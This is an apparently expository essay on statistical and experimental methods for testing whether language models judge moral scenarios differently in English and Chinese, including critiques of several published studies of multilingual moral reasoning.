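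To set the reasoning language, Li and colleagues told each model "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", or gave it the English equivalent. When told to reason in Chinese about an English story, the models almost always reasoned in Chinese. When told to reason in English about a Chinese story, six of the nine did so more than 90% of the time. DeepSeek did so 74% of the time and Grok 73%, while Ernie did so 37% of the time on the Reddit stories and 0% on the Chinese ones.

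By the study's own measure, Ernie never reasoned in English about the Chinese stories (0%), yet it blamed 43.6% of narrators when told to use English and 31.5% when told to use Chinese. If the reasoning language didn't change, it can't explain that 12-point gap, so something else in the instruction probably changed the verdicts.

Li and colleagues reply that the pattern holds among the six models that mostly reasoned in the requested language, with a reasoning effect of 5.17 points and an input effect of 3.54. This fairly answers the objection that the other three models produced the whole result, though the ratio of the two effects falls to 1.46. In those three, the reasoning effect was 10.71 points. If the language of the reasoning caused the effect, it is odd that the effect was larger in the models that switched language less reliably.

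The difference could instead come from a persona, because a model told that it is a native Chinese speaker may answer as it expects a person in China to answer. Two of the study's examples suggest this. In one, a couple ask relatives who are staying with them not to shower together, and the model defends the couple in the all-Chinese condition because shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture". In the other, it excuses a moderator for deleting controversial threads by describing how social media is managed in China. Li and colleagues picked these cases because the verdicts flipped, so they do not show how common the problem is.

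The study includes an experiment on this question, with 30 stories and three models. Li and colleagues compared a standard English prompt with the Chinese persona, and then with an instruction to answer in Chinese while applying the same moral standards as in English. The second instruction produced fewer flips:

| Model | Flips with the persona | Flips with "same standards" | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
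| Ernie | 50.0% | 36.7% | 27% |
| Qwen | 28.6% | 25.0% | 12% |
| Claude | 11.5% | 7.7% | 33% |

They conclude that persona explains only part of the effect, and rightly call the experiment exploratory. The percentages for Qwen and Claude fit a change of one story each (8 to 7 out of 28, and 3 to 2 out of 26), so the differences between models mean little. The English prompt wasn't repeated, so we can't tell how many of the remaining flips are noise. The new instruction both removed the persona and added a request about moral standards, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

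Li and colleagues' second argument against a pure persona account is that 33% to 43% of Ernie's Reddit verdicts changed with the language of the story while the reasoning language stayed the same, though their table of flip rates gives 28%. This shows that the story's language matters too, but it doesn't show what caused the change when the instruction varied.

Length is another possible cause, because the Chinese reasoning was much shorter and lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest comparing replies of similar length and adding a condition with no reasoning. An evaluator could also ask for brief reasoning in English to test whether brevity alone makes the model more lenient. If it does, length explains some of the apparent effect of Chinese.

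They argue that, for deployment, the shift in verdicts matters more than the mechanism behind it. This is unpersuasive because users rarely meet the same conditions. Few people begin a conversation by telling a model that it is a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese.

### Setting the language without a persona

Simply telling the model which language to reason in avoids the persona but may not work. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) notes that models told to "always think in German" may still think in English. A more reliable method is prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the first word or phrase of the reasoning and the model continues from there. Tam and colleagues began the reasoning with "Okay" for English and a typical opening word for each other language. In their toxicity test, QwQ-32B and Qwen3 then kept to the target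 language more than 97% of the time. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) used a translated "Okay, the user is asking" while leaving the prompt in English. An evaluator would do the same to create the condition with an English story and Chinese reasoning.

Prefilling requires a model whose reasoning the evaluator can start and read, which often means an open model. With such a model, the evaluator can also test the persona by crossing it with the prefilled language. If "You are a native Chinese speaker" lowers the blame the model assigns even when the reasoning is in English, the persona has an effect separate from that of the reasoning language.

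Forcing a model to reason in a particular language can also make it reason worse. On a set of mathematics problems, the four models Tam and colleagues tested averaged 87.7% on Chinese questions when they reasoned in English and 85.9% when they reasoned in Chinese. For Swahili, the averages were 57.4% and 25.9%. If a model's moral verdict changes when it has to reason in Swahili, the cause may therefore be worse reasoning. *MET* found that forcing Qwen3-4B to reason in the language of the question lowered its score on a multilingual moral benchmark by 2.17 points on average.

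Training a model to reason in the desired language doesn't give a clean comparison either, because training changes more than the language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes a model trained this way on mathematics, coding and logic. It scored lower than its comparison model on everyday moral scenarios from Japan and on translated English ones, which the paper attributes to a general loss of social judgement. Evaluators should instead compare the same model in both reasoning languages.

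They should also record which language each reply used. Dropping only the replies in the wrong language could leave different scenarios in each condition, because a model may use the wrong language more often on certain scenarios. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of training methods, instead limited its comparisons of English and native-language reasoning to model-language pairs where the language control had worked. A moral benchmark could do the same and report the full results alongside.

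### More languages, fewer conditions

Crossing every scenario language with every reasoning language takes n² conditions for n languages, or 36 for six. Li and colleagues point out that 3n − 2 are enough for evaluation. One way to reach that number is to cross each non-English language only with English, which takes 16 conditions for six languages. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) used a smaller design for English and nine other languages. Its models worked entirely in English, read another language but reasoned in English, or read and reasoned in the other language. This design takes 2n − 1 conditions, or 11 for six languages, but omits English input with reasoning in another language.

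Leaving out one condition can reverse a conclusion. Without English stories with Chinese reasoning, Grok's Reddit rates suggest that Chinese stories raise blame by 14 points and Chinese reasoning lowers it by 20. An evaluator who included that condition but left out Chinese stories with English reasoning would conclude that Chinese reasoning raises blame by 19 points and Chinese stories lower it by 25. For Ernie, the results are much the same whichever of the two conditions is left out, but an evaluator can't know in advance whether a model will behave like Grok or Ernie.

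Published work with more languages has mostly studied other tasks or varied only one of the two factors. *x1* (2026) found that the choice of thinking language affects mathematical and cultural reasoning. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a study protocol, treats the input language and the assigned reasoning language as separate influences, but focuses on cost and correctness. *MET* covers moral questions in many languages and varies how it controls the reasoning, but keeps the input in the native language. *One Model, Many Morals* asked models to explain their verdicts and found that the moral vocabulary of the explanations varied by language, but did not assign the reasoning language separately. As Li and colleagues note, it is still unclear whether the leniency they found is specific to Chinese or would appear in any language other than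 English.

Evaluators who can't run every combination of scenario language and reasoning language should choose the conditions that test their claim. If the claim is about what Chinese speakers receive, the scenario and question should be in Chinese and the model should reason in whatever language it normally uses. The evaluator should record that language where it is visible. If the claim is that reasoning in Chinese changes the verdict, the easiest useful condition to add is English scenarios with Chinese reasoning, because it needs no translated scenarios. A full two-by-two on 30 contested scenarios would also show whether the effect of reasoning language depends on scenario language. In the running example, with 30 replies per scenario, the two mismatched conditions would add 1,800 calls to the 6,000 already planned.

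## Estimating the difference between languages

The evaluator now has 3,000 English and 3,000 Chinese replies about the same 100 scenarios, from three translation pipelines, five wordings and both keyings. Suppose that with these controls the model calls the act wrong in 68% of English replies and 62% of Chinese ones, so the original ten-point gap shrinks to six. The standard error of that gap can be anywhere from 1 to 5 points, depending on what the evaluator counts as an independent observation, and that choice changes the conclusion.

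### One score for each scenario

The evaluator averages the replies to each scenario in stages, separately in each language:

1. over repeated runs of an identical prompt
2. over the orders of the answer options
3. over the two keyings, which gives the judgement score for one wording
4. over the wordings and pairs of terms
5. over the renderings

This leaves one English and one Chinese score per scenario. If Anna's scenario scores 73% in English and 60% in Chinese, the difference is 13 points. The gap between the languages is the average of this difference across the 100 scenarios.

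Averaging in stages gives the same result as averaging all the replies at once if every prompt has the same number of replies. The results can differ when the numbers are uneven, as they usually are after refusals or extra runs. Suppose 12 of 20 Chinese replies to "Was it wrong?" condemn Anna, as do 8 of 10 replies to "Was it acceptable?" Pooling the 30 replies gives 67%. Averaging the rates for the two questions, 60% and 80%, gives 70%. This weights the questions equally, so the preference for answering "no" cancels out.

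Sometimes a stage has nothing to average. If the model declines every "acceptable" question about Anna in Chinese, her Chinese score would come only from the other keying and include all of that keying's bias. Huang and colleagues therefore scored a story only where both keyings had usable replies. A comparison between languages must also leave out the matching English replies, so that both scores cover the same questions.

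### What counts as an independent observation

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models through their differences on each question rather than through their overall averages. The same formula works for one model in two languages:

standard error = √(variance of the 100 differences / 100)

Some acts look worse than others in any language, and subtracting removes that variation. With the variances assumed for the running example, the possible analyses of the six-point gap are:

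| What the analyst treats as independent | Standard error, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 6,000 replies | 1.2 | 4 to 8 |
| 100 English scores and 100 unrelated Chinese scores | 5.3 | −4 to 16 |
| 100 differences, one per scenario | 2.4 | 1 to 11 |
| 100 differences, plus the general effects of pipelines and wordings | 3.6 | −1 to 13 |

The first row shows the result of counting every reply as independent. If the true standard error is 3.6 points, an analyst who uses 1.2 will find a statistically significant gap about half the time when none exists. Miller shows the same problem in MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems that each appear in several languages. For Anthropic's models, the standard error of the overall score was 1.88 times as large when he treated the versions of a problem as one cluster. Although the correlation between versions of a problem makes an overall average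 less certain, it makes a difference between languages more certain because the shared difficulty cancels out.

Resampling is another way to get the third row. The evaluator draws 100 scenarios at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all the replies to each one in both languages. The evaluator then recalculates the gap, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. Miller considers resampling unnecessary for simple averages, but it is useful for correlations and other statistics that lack a convenient formula. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether further training changes a model's behaviour, using six paraphrases of most questions. He resampled whole questions, keeping each one's paraphrases together, because answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree.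 *evalci* (2026), a Python library, automates paired and clustered comparisons.

Resampling scenarios is not enough when the languages differ in their translators. If the Chinese pipelines produce mild wording in every scenario, all 100 differences rise by the same amount and their spread stays the same. Neither the formula nor the resampling accounts for this error, so the interval in the third row excludes zero when it shouldn't. The fourth row adds the missing variance from translation. Huang and colleagues resampled stories but not translations, so their intervals also omit this variance.

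Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons between models, the noise between answers to the same question usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he puts the standard error of a typical difference between two models at about 6 points with unpaired scores, 4 with paired scores, and 1 or 2 with paired scores averaged over many answers per problem. The running example fits this pattern, with a run variance of 0.08 against 0.0325 for the scenario-specific effects of language and translation. The advice to spend little on repeated runs still holds, because 30 replies per scenario already average away most of that noise. Wang's comparisons also contain no translation error, since his models all read the same text.

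### A mixed-effects logistic model

A regression can estimate the gap and the sources of error together. The outcome is a single reply, which either asserts that the act was wrong or doesn't. If p is the probability that it does, the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), and the model is:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁·language + β₂·keying + β₃·language·keying + β₄·order + β₅·language·order + scenario + scenario·language + pipeline + pipeline·scenario + wording + wording·language

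Language is coded +½ for English and −½ for Chinese, so β₁ is the language effect in log-odds. Keying and order are also coded ±½. The β terms are fixed effects, meaning the model estimates a separate value for each. The other terms are random effects, meaning the model treats their values as draws from a wider population and estimates how much that population varies.

| Factor | Treatment | Reason |
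|---|---|---|
| Language | Fixed | The claim is about English and Chinese, not about languages in general |
| Keying and option order | Fixed | Each has two levels, and the test uses both |
| Scenario | Random | The 100 acts stand for others like them |
| Pipeline, nested in language | Random | Other translators could have done the work |
| Wording | Random | The five phrasings stand for others |

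There is no term for runs, because a logistic model already implies that replies with the same p will vary. Messing makes similar choices in his linear version. He treats items and prompt wordings as random, but treats the language model as fixed because researchers choose it deliberately. In R's lme4 package, the model above is:

`glmer(wrong ~ language*(keying + order) + (1 + language | scenario) + (1 | pipeline) + (1 | pipeline:scenario) + (1 + language | wording), family = binomial)`

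Each pipeline needs a different label in each language, even if the same program produced both sets of renderings.

The log-odds scale keeps predicted probabilities below 100%, whereas adding percentage points can push them above it. An increase of 0.5 in log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 62%, but one of 95% only to 97%. To report the result in percentage points, the evaluator calculates each scenario's predicted probability in both languages and averages the differences.

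Leaving out random effects can undo the benefit. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which compared chatbots with and without web search, among other conditions, gave each prompt a random intercept, meaning its own general level. In a comparison between languages, an intercept for each scenario would not be enough. It would make Anna's scenario differ from the others by the same amount in both languages, and any departure from that would count as independent noise in each reply. In the running example, the standard error would fall below one point.

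Scenarios should be treated as random only if the claim extends beyond these 100. *New Report*, which the US standards agency NIST published in February 2026, notes that two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider range of similar questions. Likewise, the six-point gap is significant for these scenarios alone, where the standard error is 3.0 points and the 95% interval just excludes zero, but not for the wider range. NIST also found that mixed models can give narrower intervals than simple averages but require more assumptions.

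### Three pipelines are very few

The standard error of 3.6 points is based on variances assumed for the running example. An evaluator has to estimate them, and three pipelines per language provide little information about how much translators differ. Estimating each language's average uses one of its three degrees of freedom, leaving four across the two languages. If pipelines were the only source of error, the 95% interval would have to extend 2.78 standard errors on either side of the gap instead of the usual 1.96.

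They account for roughly half the variance here, so the correction is smaller. Satterthwaite's approximation, a standard way to combine sources of error with different degrees of freedom, gives about 13 degrees of freedom overall. The 95% interval, which was about −1 to 13 points before the correction, widens to about −2 to 14.

Even this interval depends on an uncertain estimate of how much translators typically shift the average. If the evaluator estimates 3 points, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 9, and at 9 the standard error of the gap would be about 7.5 points. With so few pipelines, software also often estimates the pipeline variance as exactly zero. The standard error would then fall to 2.7 points and the interval would exclude zero, only because three translators happened to agree. Resampling the pipelines along with the scenarios doesn't solve the problem,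 because resampling from three understates their variance by a third on average.

Kaplan's null test compares two samples from an unchanged model, which should show no difference. The evaluator can run a similar check by comparing Chinese scores from two pipelines. With the variances in the running example, these scores would typically differ by 4 or 5 points, which is almost as large as the gap between the languages.

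### Neither a difference nor equivalence

The six-point gap is 1.65 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.10, or 0.12 using a t distribution with 13 degrees of freedom. This result does not establish that the languages differ, and showing that they agree would require a separate test.

The usual one is an equivalence test, which the psychologist Daniël Lakens made widely known in his field with a 2017 primer. An ordinary test starts from the assumption of no difference and looks for evidence against it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as the equivalence margin, here 5 points, and looks for evidence against that. It consists of two one-sided tests:

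- Could the model be 5 or more points harsher in English? The measured gap is already above 5, so the test can't rule this out.
- Could the model be 5 or more points harsher in Chinese? The measured gap is 11 points away from −5, or three standard errors, so the test rules this out.

Equivalence requires both tests to succeed. With each at the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to lie between −5 and 5. The interval here runs from about 0 to 12, or slightly wider with the correction for few pipelines. The table compares this result with three others, using the simpler intervals:

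| Gap and standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ± 3.6 | −1 to 13 | 0 to 12 | Neither a difference nor equivalence |
| 10 ± 3.6 | 3 to 17 | 4 to 16 | A difference, possibly smaller than the margin |
| 1 ± 1.5 | −2 to 4 | −1.5 to 3.5 | Equivalence |
| 3 ± 1.0 | 1 to 5 | 1.4 to 4.6 | A real difference too small to matter |

The evaluator should report the first result as inconclusive and state how large a gap could remain undetected, as Kaplan routinely does for changes. Here, that gap is 12 or 13 points. An evaluator who chose the margin only after seeing this result could set it at 13 and claim equivalence.

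*Moral Reasoning Across Languages* bases part of its case for inconsistency on Mann-Whitney tests, which check whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. It reports that "most comparisons across languages fail to reach significance, indicating inconsistency in multilingual moral reasoning". This inference is backwards, because a significant result would have been evidence that the languages differed. A non-significant result means only that the test didn't detect a difference, so it supports neither inconsistency nor consistency.

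The paper's accuracy figures are better evidence for its conclusion. On paragraph-length scenarios, all five models were 3.0 to 7.7 points more accurate in English than in Chinese. A Mann-Whitney test on those ten scores gives a p-value of 0.22, because it treats the two languages' scores as unrelated and the models differ greatly. A paired t-test on the five differences gives 0.009. There is reason for some caution about that result, since two of the models are versions of GPT and two are versions of Llama 3, and neither test allows for translation error. But the difference was fairly clear, and the choice of test may have hidden it.

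### Harsher overall, or harsher about different acts

β₁ measures the general shift in severity between languages, such as a model being harsher in English. The scenario·language term measures how far individual acts depart from that shift, and it is needed to tell whether the model ranks wrongs differently. An evaluator who reports only β₁ can miss changes that disappear in the average. Kaplan found that a single overall score would have missed the effects of training a model on harmful advice, because the change was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour.

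The simplest way to measure how similarly the model ranks the acts in English and Chinese is to divide the correlation between the two sets of scenario scores by the highest correlation that noise would allow. In the running example, that maximum is about 0.95 and the expected correlation is 0.79, so the corrected correlation is about 0.83. The order is mostly the same in both languages, but some acts rank differently.

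A general shift between languages can look like a change in priorities if the evaluator measures it in percentage points. The same shift in log-odds changes the percentage much more for contested acts than for acts the model almost always condemns. The order of the acts stays the same, so what the contested acts involve isn't needed to explain their larger gaps.

Li and colleagues drew a similar distinction using moral concerns. They fitted a logistic regression for each model and language condition to predict the verdict from ratings of seven concerns, with authority divided into family and social authority. The intercept represents general severity, and the coefficients show which concerns go with harsher verdicts. The intercept changed with the language of the reasoning, but the order of the coefficients stayed similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. For comparison, swapping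 three separate pairs of neighbours in a list of seven gives 0.89. Li and colleagues describe their result as drift in calibration but not in values.

This is good evidence against a wholesale change in priorities. Some of the remaining disagreement may be noise, because coefficients from two sets of English replies wouldn't match perfectly either. But the result doesn't show that the model ranks individual acts in the same order in both languages, because two stories with the same seven ratings could change places in Chinese without affecting the coefficients.

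### Scenarios that behave oddly in one language

Test designers check questions for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal overall ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. If French and German pupils do equally well on a maths test overall but the Germans do far worse on one question, a bad translation is an obvious possible cause. The check compares pupils of equal ability because otherwise it would flag every question whenever one group was better at maths.

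In a moral test, overall severity takes the place of ability. Suppose the model condemns Anna in 80% of English replies and 40% of Chinese ones. Her gap is 40 points, and 34 of them remain after subtracting the general gap of 6. If the test covers several models, the evaluator can use a regression:

log-odds = scenario + severity of the model in that language + c·language

The severity comes from the other scenarios, and c is the scenario's own language effect. If c differs between harsh and lenient models, the evaluator can add a term for that difference.

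Comparing models helps to find the cause of a difference between languages. If eight models from different companies all excuse Anna in Chinese, the Chinese text is a more likely cause than eight separate shifts in values. If only one model does, the cause is more likely to be the model itself. Similarly, an odd result from only one of the three pipelines suggests a problem with that pipeline's translation.

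Educational testers often remove a flagged question, but benchmark designers shouldn't do so automatically. The difference may be what the test is meant to measure, and deleting the scenarios with the largest gaps makes any model look more consistent. They should check a flagged scenario against the fact list and remove it only if the translation fails that check. The method also can't detect a translator who softens every act equally, because it only compares scenarios with each other.

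Running this check on 100 scenarios creates a problem of its own. Translation and run noise give Anna's gap a standard error of about 14 points, so an excess of 34 points has a p-value of about 0.02. That would be notable if Anna's were the only scenario, but at the 5% level about five scenarios in a hundred will be flagged by chance. A Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so Anna would need a p-value below 0.0005. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged scenarios instead of trying to avoid even one. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank × 0.05/100:

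| Rank | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.0031 | 0.0020 |
| 5 (Anna) | 0.02 | 0.0025 |

The procedure flags every scenario down to the last one that meets its threshold. If no later p-value meets its threshold, the procedure flags the first three scenarios here but not Anna's. The mixed model instead pulls noisy estimates towards the average. It would reduce Anna's excess from 34 points to about 24, which is a better guess at what a repeat of the test would find.

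Correcting for multiple comparisons matters for headline results too. Eight models in six languages give 120 comparisons between pairs of languages, and about six of those would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if there were no real differences. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to its primary tests and labelled the rest exploratory. Li and colleagues made no formal correction, relying instead on results that appeared in both of their sets of stories. This is reasonable for the effect of the reasoning language, which appeared in both, but not for Grok's interaction, which appeared in only one. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix standard errors that are too small.

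### Comparing whole profiles

Comparing several models can also show whether each one remains recognisable when the language changes. In Huang and colleagues' matching test, the closest match for 39 of the 48 profiles was the same model in another language. To remove what the models had in common, they first subtracted the average of all the models on each story within each language, and then the profile's own average. For example, if the models average 50% on a story in Chinese, and a model that is generally 5 points harsher than average in Chinese scores 70%, the story's entry in that model's profile is +15 points.

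The count of 39 comes from lettered propositions. With free sentences it was only 15, against about 5 by chance.

If a translation softens an act for every model, it lowers the average for that story, and subtracting the consensus removes the error. But the subtraction also removes any real effect of language that the models share. If all eight models were ten points harsher in English, their profiles would not change, so the count of 39 is no evidence against a general language effect.

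The subtraction also makes different models in the same language look less alike than they are, because their deviations from the shared average must sum to zero. This slightly favours matches with the same model. Excluding the other seven models in the same language from each profile's possible matches would raise the number of matches expected by chance from 5 to 6, still far below 39.

The average absolute difference between scores, which involves no subtraction of the consensus, is easier to interpret. With lettered propositions, it was 0.10 per story for the same model in two languages and 0.15 for two models in the same language. Changing the model therefore mattered more than changing the language, but the advantage depended on the kind of story:

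| Stories | Same model, two languages | Two models, same language |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Contested | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Violations | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The models also varied greatly. With the consensus removed, correlations between a model's profiles in different languages ranged from 0.69 to 0.97 for GPT-6.1 sol and from about zero to 0.54 for GPT-6 luna, so an average over eight models would describe neither well.

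The number of matches fell from 39 to 15, although the only intended change was the form of the answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that this happened because free sentences produce less graded scores, but they say their comparison doesn't establish it. A story's score was exactly 0 or 1 in 81% of cases with free sentences and 49% with letters, and a profile made mostly of zeros and ones shows less of how a model differs from its peers. Part of this gap arises because letter scores also average over two option orders. With one order and one run, the share of letter scores at 0 or 1 rose to 57%, so most of the gap remained.

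Two other features of the data probably contributed. Free sentences gave usable verdicts less often, which left fewer stories for comparing profiles. The models' scores were also closer together, with an average difference of 0.09 between two models in the same language instead of 0.15. A count of nearest matches is sensitive to small changes like these, because each profile is compared with 42 profiles from other models and only one of them has to be closer than the model's own. The average correlation between a model's own profiles fell much less than the count, from 0.56 to 0.45. The drop to 15 is therefore weak evidence that models lose their character when they answer freely, but it shows that the figure of 39 depends on asking for a letter.

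## Deciding whether a remaining difference is a difference in values

Suppose the evaluator repeats the test with ten translation pipelines per language instead of three. The model still condemns the act in 68% of English replies and 62% of Chinese ones, but the standard error of the difference falls to 2.9 points, so its 95% interval just excludes zero. Translation, wording and chance no longer easily explain the gap. But the model may miss details when it reads Chinese, or the Chinese question may express a more serious accusation. Even if the model does apply a milder standard in Chinese, people can disagree about whether that amounts to different values.

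### Four rival explanations

The list of morally relevant facts can also serve as a comprehension test. The evaluator asks the model the same factual questions that human raters answered about the wording variants, in a separate call so that the questions don't influence the verdict. Suppose the model gets every fact right in 96 of the 100 scenarios in English, 82 in Chinese, and 80 in both. If the gap on those 80 shrinks to one point, misreading is the likely cause, but if it stays near six, the evaluator can look for other causes.

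Misreading should also affect the verdicts, because a model that misses details is worse at telling acts apart. It will condemn fewer clear violations and more harmless acts, whereas a model with a milder standard will condemn fewer of both. Neither check is perfect, because a model may state a fact correctly when asked and still overlook it when judging. Stating the fact explicitly in the scenario, in both languages, shows whether the verdict changes.

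The Chinese texts may also differ from the English in register, or how formal they sound. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not separate register from language, because Reddit slang and formal Chinese prose differ in both. To test the effect of register, the evaluator writes a casual and a formal version of some scenarios in each language and has native speakers confirm that the versions differ in formality. If formality lowers condemnation by six points in English too, and native readers find the main Chinese texts more formal than the English ones, register could account for the whole gap.

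Terms of blame are harder to deal with, because their strength may differ in every possible translation. Suppose native speakers rate the severity of three terms from 0 to 10, and the model answers a question with each:

| Term in the question | Rated severity | Replies that condemn the act |
|---|---|---|
| "wrong" | 5 | 68% |
| 错 (*cuò*, also "mistaken") | 4 | 70% |
| 不道德 (*bú dàodé*, "immoral") | 7 | 46% |

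With 错 the model looks slightly harsher in Chinese, and with 不道德 it looks far more lenient. Interpolating linearly between the two Chinese results gives 62% for a term as severe as "wrong", six points below the English figure. This estimate depends on English and Chinese raters using the scale the same way, so it is better to have bilingual people rate all the terms together. The evaluator can also ask questions that don't use a term of blame, such as "Should Anna apologise to her father?"

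The last explanation is safety training that differs by language. If a developer used more examples of cautious answers in English than in other languages, the gap should be largest on subjects that the training covers, such as drugs and violence, and small on subjects such as lost wallets. With an open model, the evaluator can also test the version released before this training, if there is one, and should count refusals separately in both versions. Unlike the other explanations, this one is consistent with a difference in values, because a model that safety training has made stricter about drugs in English does apply a stricter standard in English. The training explains where the difference came from, though the developer may not have intended it.

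### When averages can be compared

Psychologists have long had the same problem with questionnaires that they translate for use in several countries. A simple model of a person's answer to one item is:

answer = a + b × concern

The concern is what the questionnaire should measure, such as how much the person cares about loyalty. The number b is how much the answer changes with that concern, and a is the item's general level. Suppose two populations care about loyalty equally, at 3 on some scale, and b is 1 in both languages. If the translator chose a Chinese phrase that people are less likely to endorse, a might be 0 in English and −0.5 in Chinese. The average answers would then be 3.0 in English and 2.5 in Chinese because of the translation alone.

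An instrument has measurement invariance if people with the same level of concern give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually check this in steps, testing whether the same items go together in every group, then whether the slope b is equal across groups, and then whether the intercept a is equal too. If only b is equal, they can still compare within-group differences across groups, because a cancels out of those differences. To compare group averages, they need both a and b to be equal.

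The psychologist Mohammad Atari and colleagues faced this requirement with the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2), published in 2023. It has 36 statements, six for each of six concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. In one study, 3,902 people from 19 populations answered it. With so many groups, a and b are rarely exactly the same in every group for every statement. The researchers therefore used alignment, a method that allows small differences and searches for estimates that make a and b nearly the same across groups for most statements. They concluded that the questionnaire works well across cultures.

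That conclusion is about people, and a model may react to a Chinese phrase quite differently than Chinese speakers do. The statistics are also hard to apply to a model, because estimating b requires respondents who differ from one another, and 3,000 replies from one model still come from one respondent. An evaluator could treat a few dozen models as the respondents, or use scenarios that range from trivial to grave.

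Even then, verdicts alone can't establish that a is equal in both languages. If the accusation in the Chinese question is graver, the log-odds of condemnation fall by the same amount for every act. The replies would be the same if the questions were equally severe but the model were more lenient in Chinese. A check for scenarios with unusual results in one language won't detect either difference, so the evaluator needs outside information, such as the ratings of the terms of blame.

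### Severity, priorities and conduct

People who say that a model has different values in Chinese might mean that it condemns acts less readily, that it gives more weight to some considerations, such as loyalty to family, or that it behaves differently in ordinary conversations. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) takes the last approach and defines values as normative considerations that a model's responses state or demonstrate. A model can differ in one of these ways without differing in the others. For example, it could be more lenient in Chinese on every subject and still put honesty before politeness in both languages.

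Li and colleagues' finding that priorities stay similar while severity shifts is the best evidence so far on the first two meanings. Ernie shows the pattern most clearly. For a Reddit story rated zero on all the moral concerns, the regression gives a 55% chance of blame when the story and the reasoning are in English and 28% when both are in Chinese. Yet the order in which the concerns influenced its verdicts changed little. All the models' rank correlations exceeded 0.82. (The appendix figures for individual models average about 0.93, so the published average of 0.88 may even understate the stability.)

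A high correlation is easier to get with only seven coefficients. In most conditions, care for others had by far the largest influence, making models more forgiving of narrators who acted out of it. If care always ranked at the same end and the other six concerns were in random order, the correlation would average about 0.38. The observed correlation of 0.88 is well above that, but part of it comes from this single dominant concern.

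The ratings behind the coefficients also came from language models. Two bilingual members of the research team rated 40 deliberately difficult cases. The rank correlation between their ratings and the models' median rating was 0.65 for care, 0.20 for authority and −0.27 for equality, so the positions of some concerns in the ranking depend on ratings that people might not reproduce. The study covers only English and Chinese.

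The term of blame may also explain the shift in severity. The prompt used the English term "the asshole" for a narrator who was to blame, and a model that reasons in Chinese has to find a Chinese equivalent. If that equivalent is harsher, fewer narrators would deserve it, and the intercept would fall without any change in the order of the concerns. Li and colleagues suggest that a shift in severity may be easier to correct than a change in priorities. That seems plausible, but a developer would first need to know whether the model applied a different standard or only interpreted the question differently.

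### Diverging verdicts and similar reasoning

*One Model, Many Morals* is a much broader study, testing 13 open-weight models of 2 to 70 billion parameters in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. It uses scenarios with human labels. The labels in MoralExceptQA and ETHICS originated in English, those in CMoralEval originated in Chinese, and those in UniMoral come from speakers of each of the six languages. The results are F1 scores, which measure agreement with the labels on a scale from 0 to 1.

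English and Chinese verdicts differed on 21% of the translated English scenarios. On UniMoral, the average F1 was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models therefore agreed with English speakers about English dilemmas far more than with Hindi speakers about Hindi ones.

I doubt that values explain the lowest scores. With two equally common answers, guessing gives an F1 of about 0.5, and always giving the same answer gives about 0.33. For different values to produce the lowest scores, a model would have to disagree with Hindi speakers more than half the time. Individual results are also erratic. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.93 in English and 0.13 in Hindi on questions about duties, but 0.93 in Hindi on questions about justice. OLMo-2, which was trained mainly on English text, scored 0.90 in Hindi on the questions about duties.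 Unusable replies may be part of the reason, because in the only example the paper prints in full, the program could not read a verdict in the Hindi reply.

On the Chinese-origin scenarios, models did slightly better in English than in Chinese, but the best result in any language was 0.51, in Russian. Each item paired a situation with either the right or the wrong action, so if the two were equally common, the models were barely better than guessing. Small differences between languages at that level don't rule out an advantage for English labels, and they are weak evidence of whose morality the models follow.

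The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B score each explanation for its use of ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for well-being, ranked first in every language except Hindi, where ethics based on rules and duties ranked first. The explanations also had similar stages, such as identifying the problem and applying a principle. An expert who scored 40 explanations in English and Hindi mostly agreed with the automatic scores.

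The paper's main contrast is that reasoning converges while verdicts diverge, but its evidence on reasoning is weaker than its evidence on verdicts. All the explanations came from Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the best average score, whereas the verdicts came from all 13 models. Many prompts also specified which kind of ethics to use. For example, the Hindi prompt for one set began by describing the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics. If prompts in every language specify the same mixture of frameworks, the explanations will contain similar mixtures whatever the model would have written without those instructions.

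Few significant links appeared between human values and the models' choices. UniMoral includes MFQ-2 profiles of the people who judged its dilemmas, and the researchers tested whether these profiles predicted what the models chose. They merged equality and proportionality into one concern, although separating the two was a main change in the MFQ-2. Of the resulting 30 combinations of concern and language, four were significant, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. Fairness was significant in English and, in the opposite direction, in Spanish. Authority and sanctity were significant in Russian, and care was not significant in any language.

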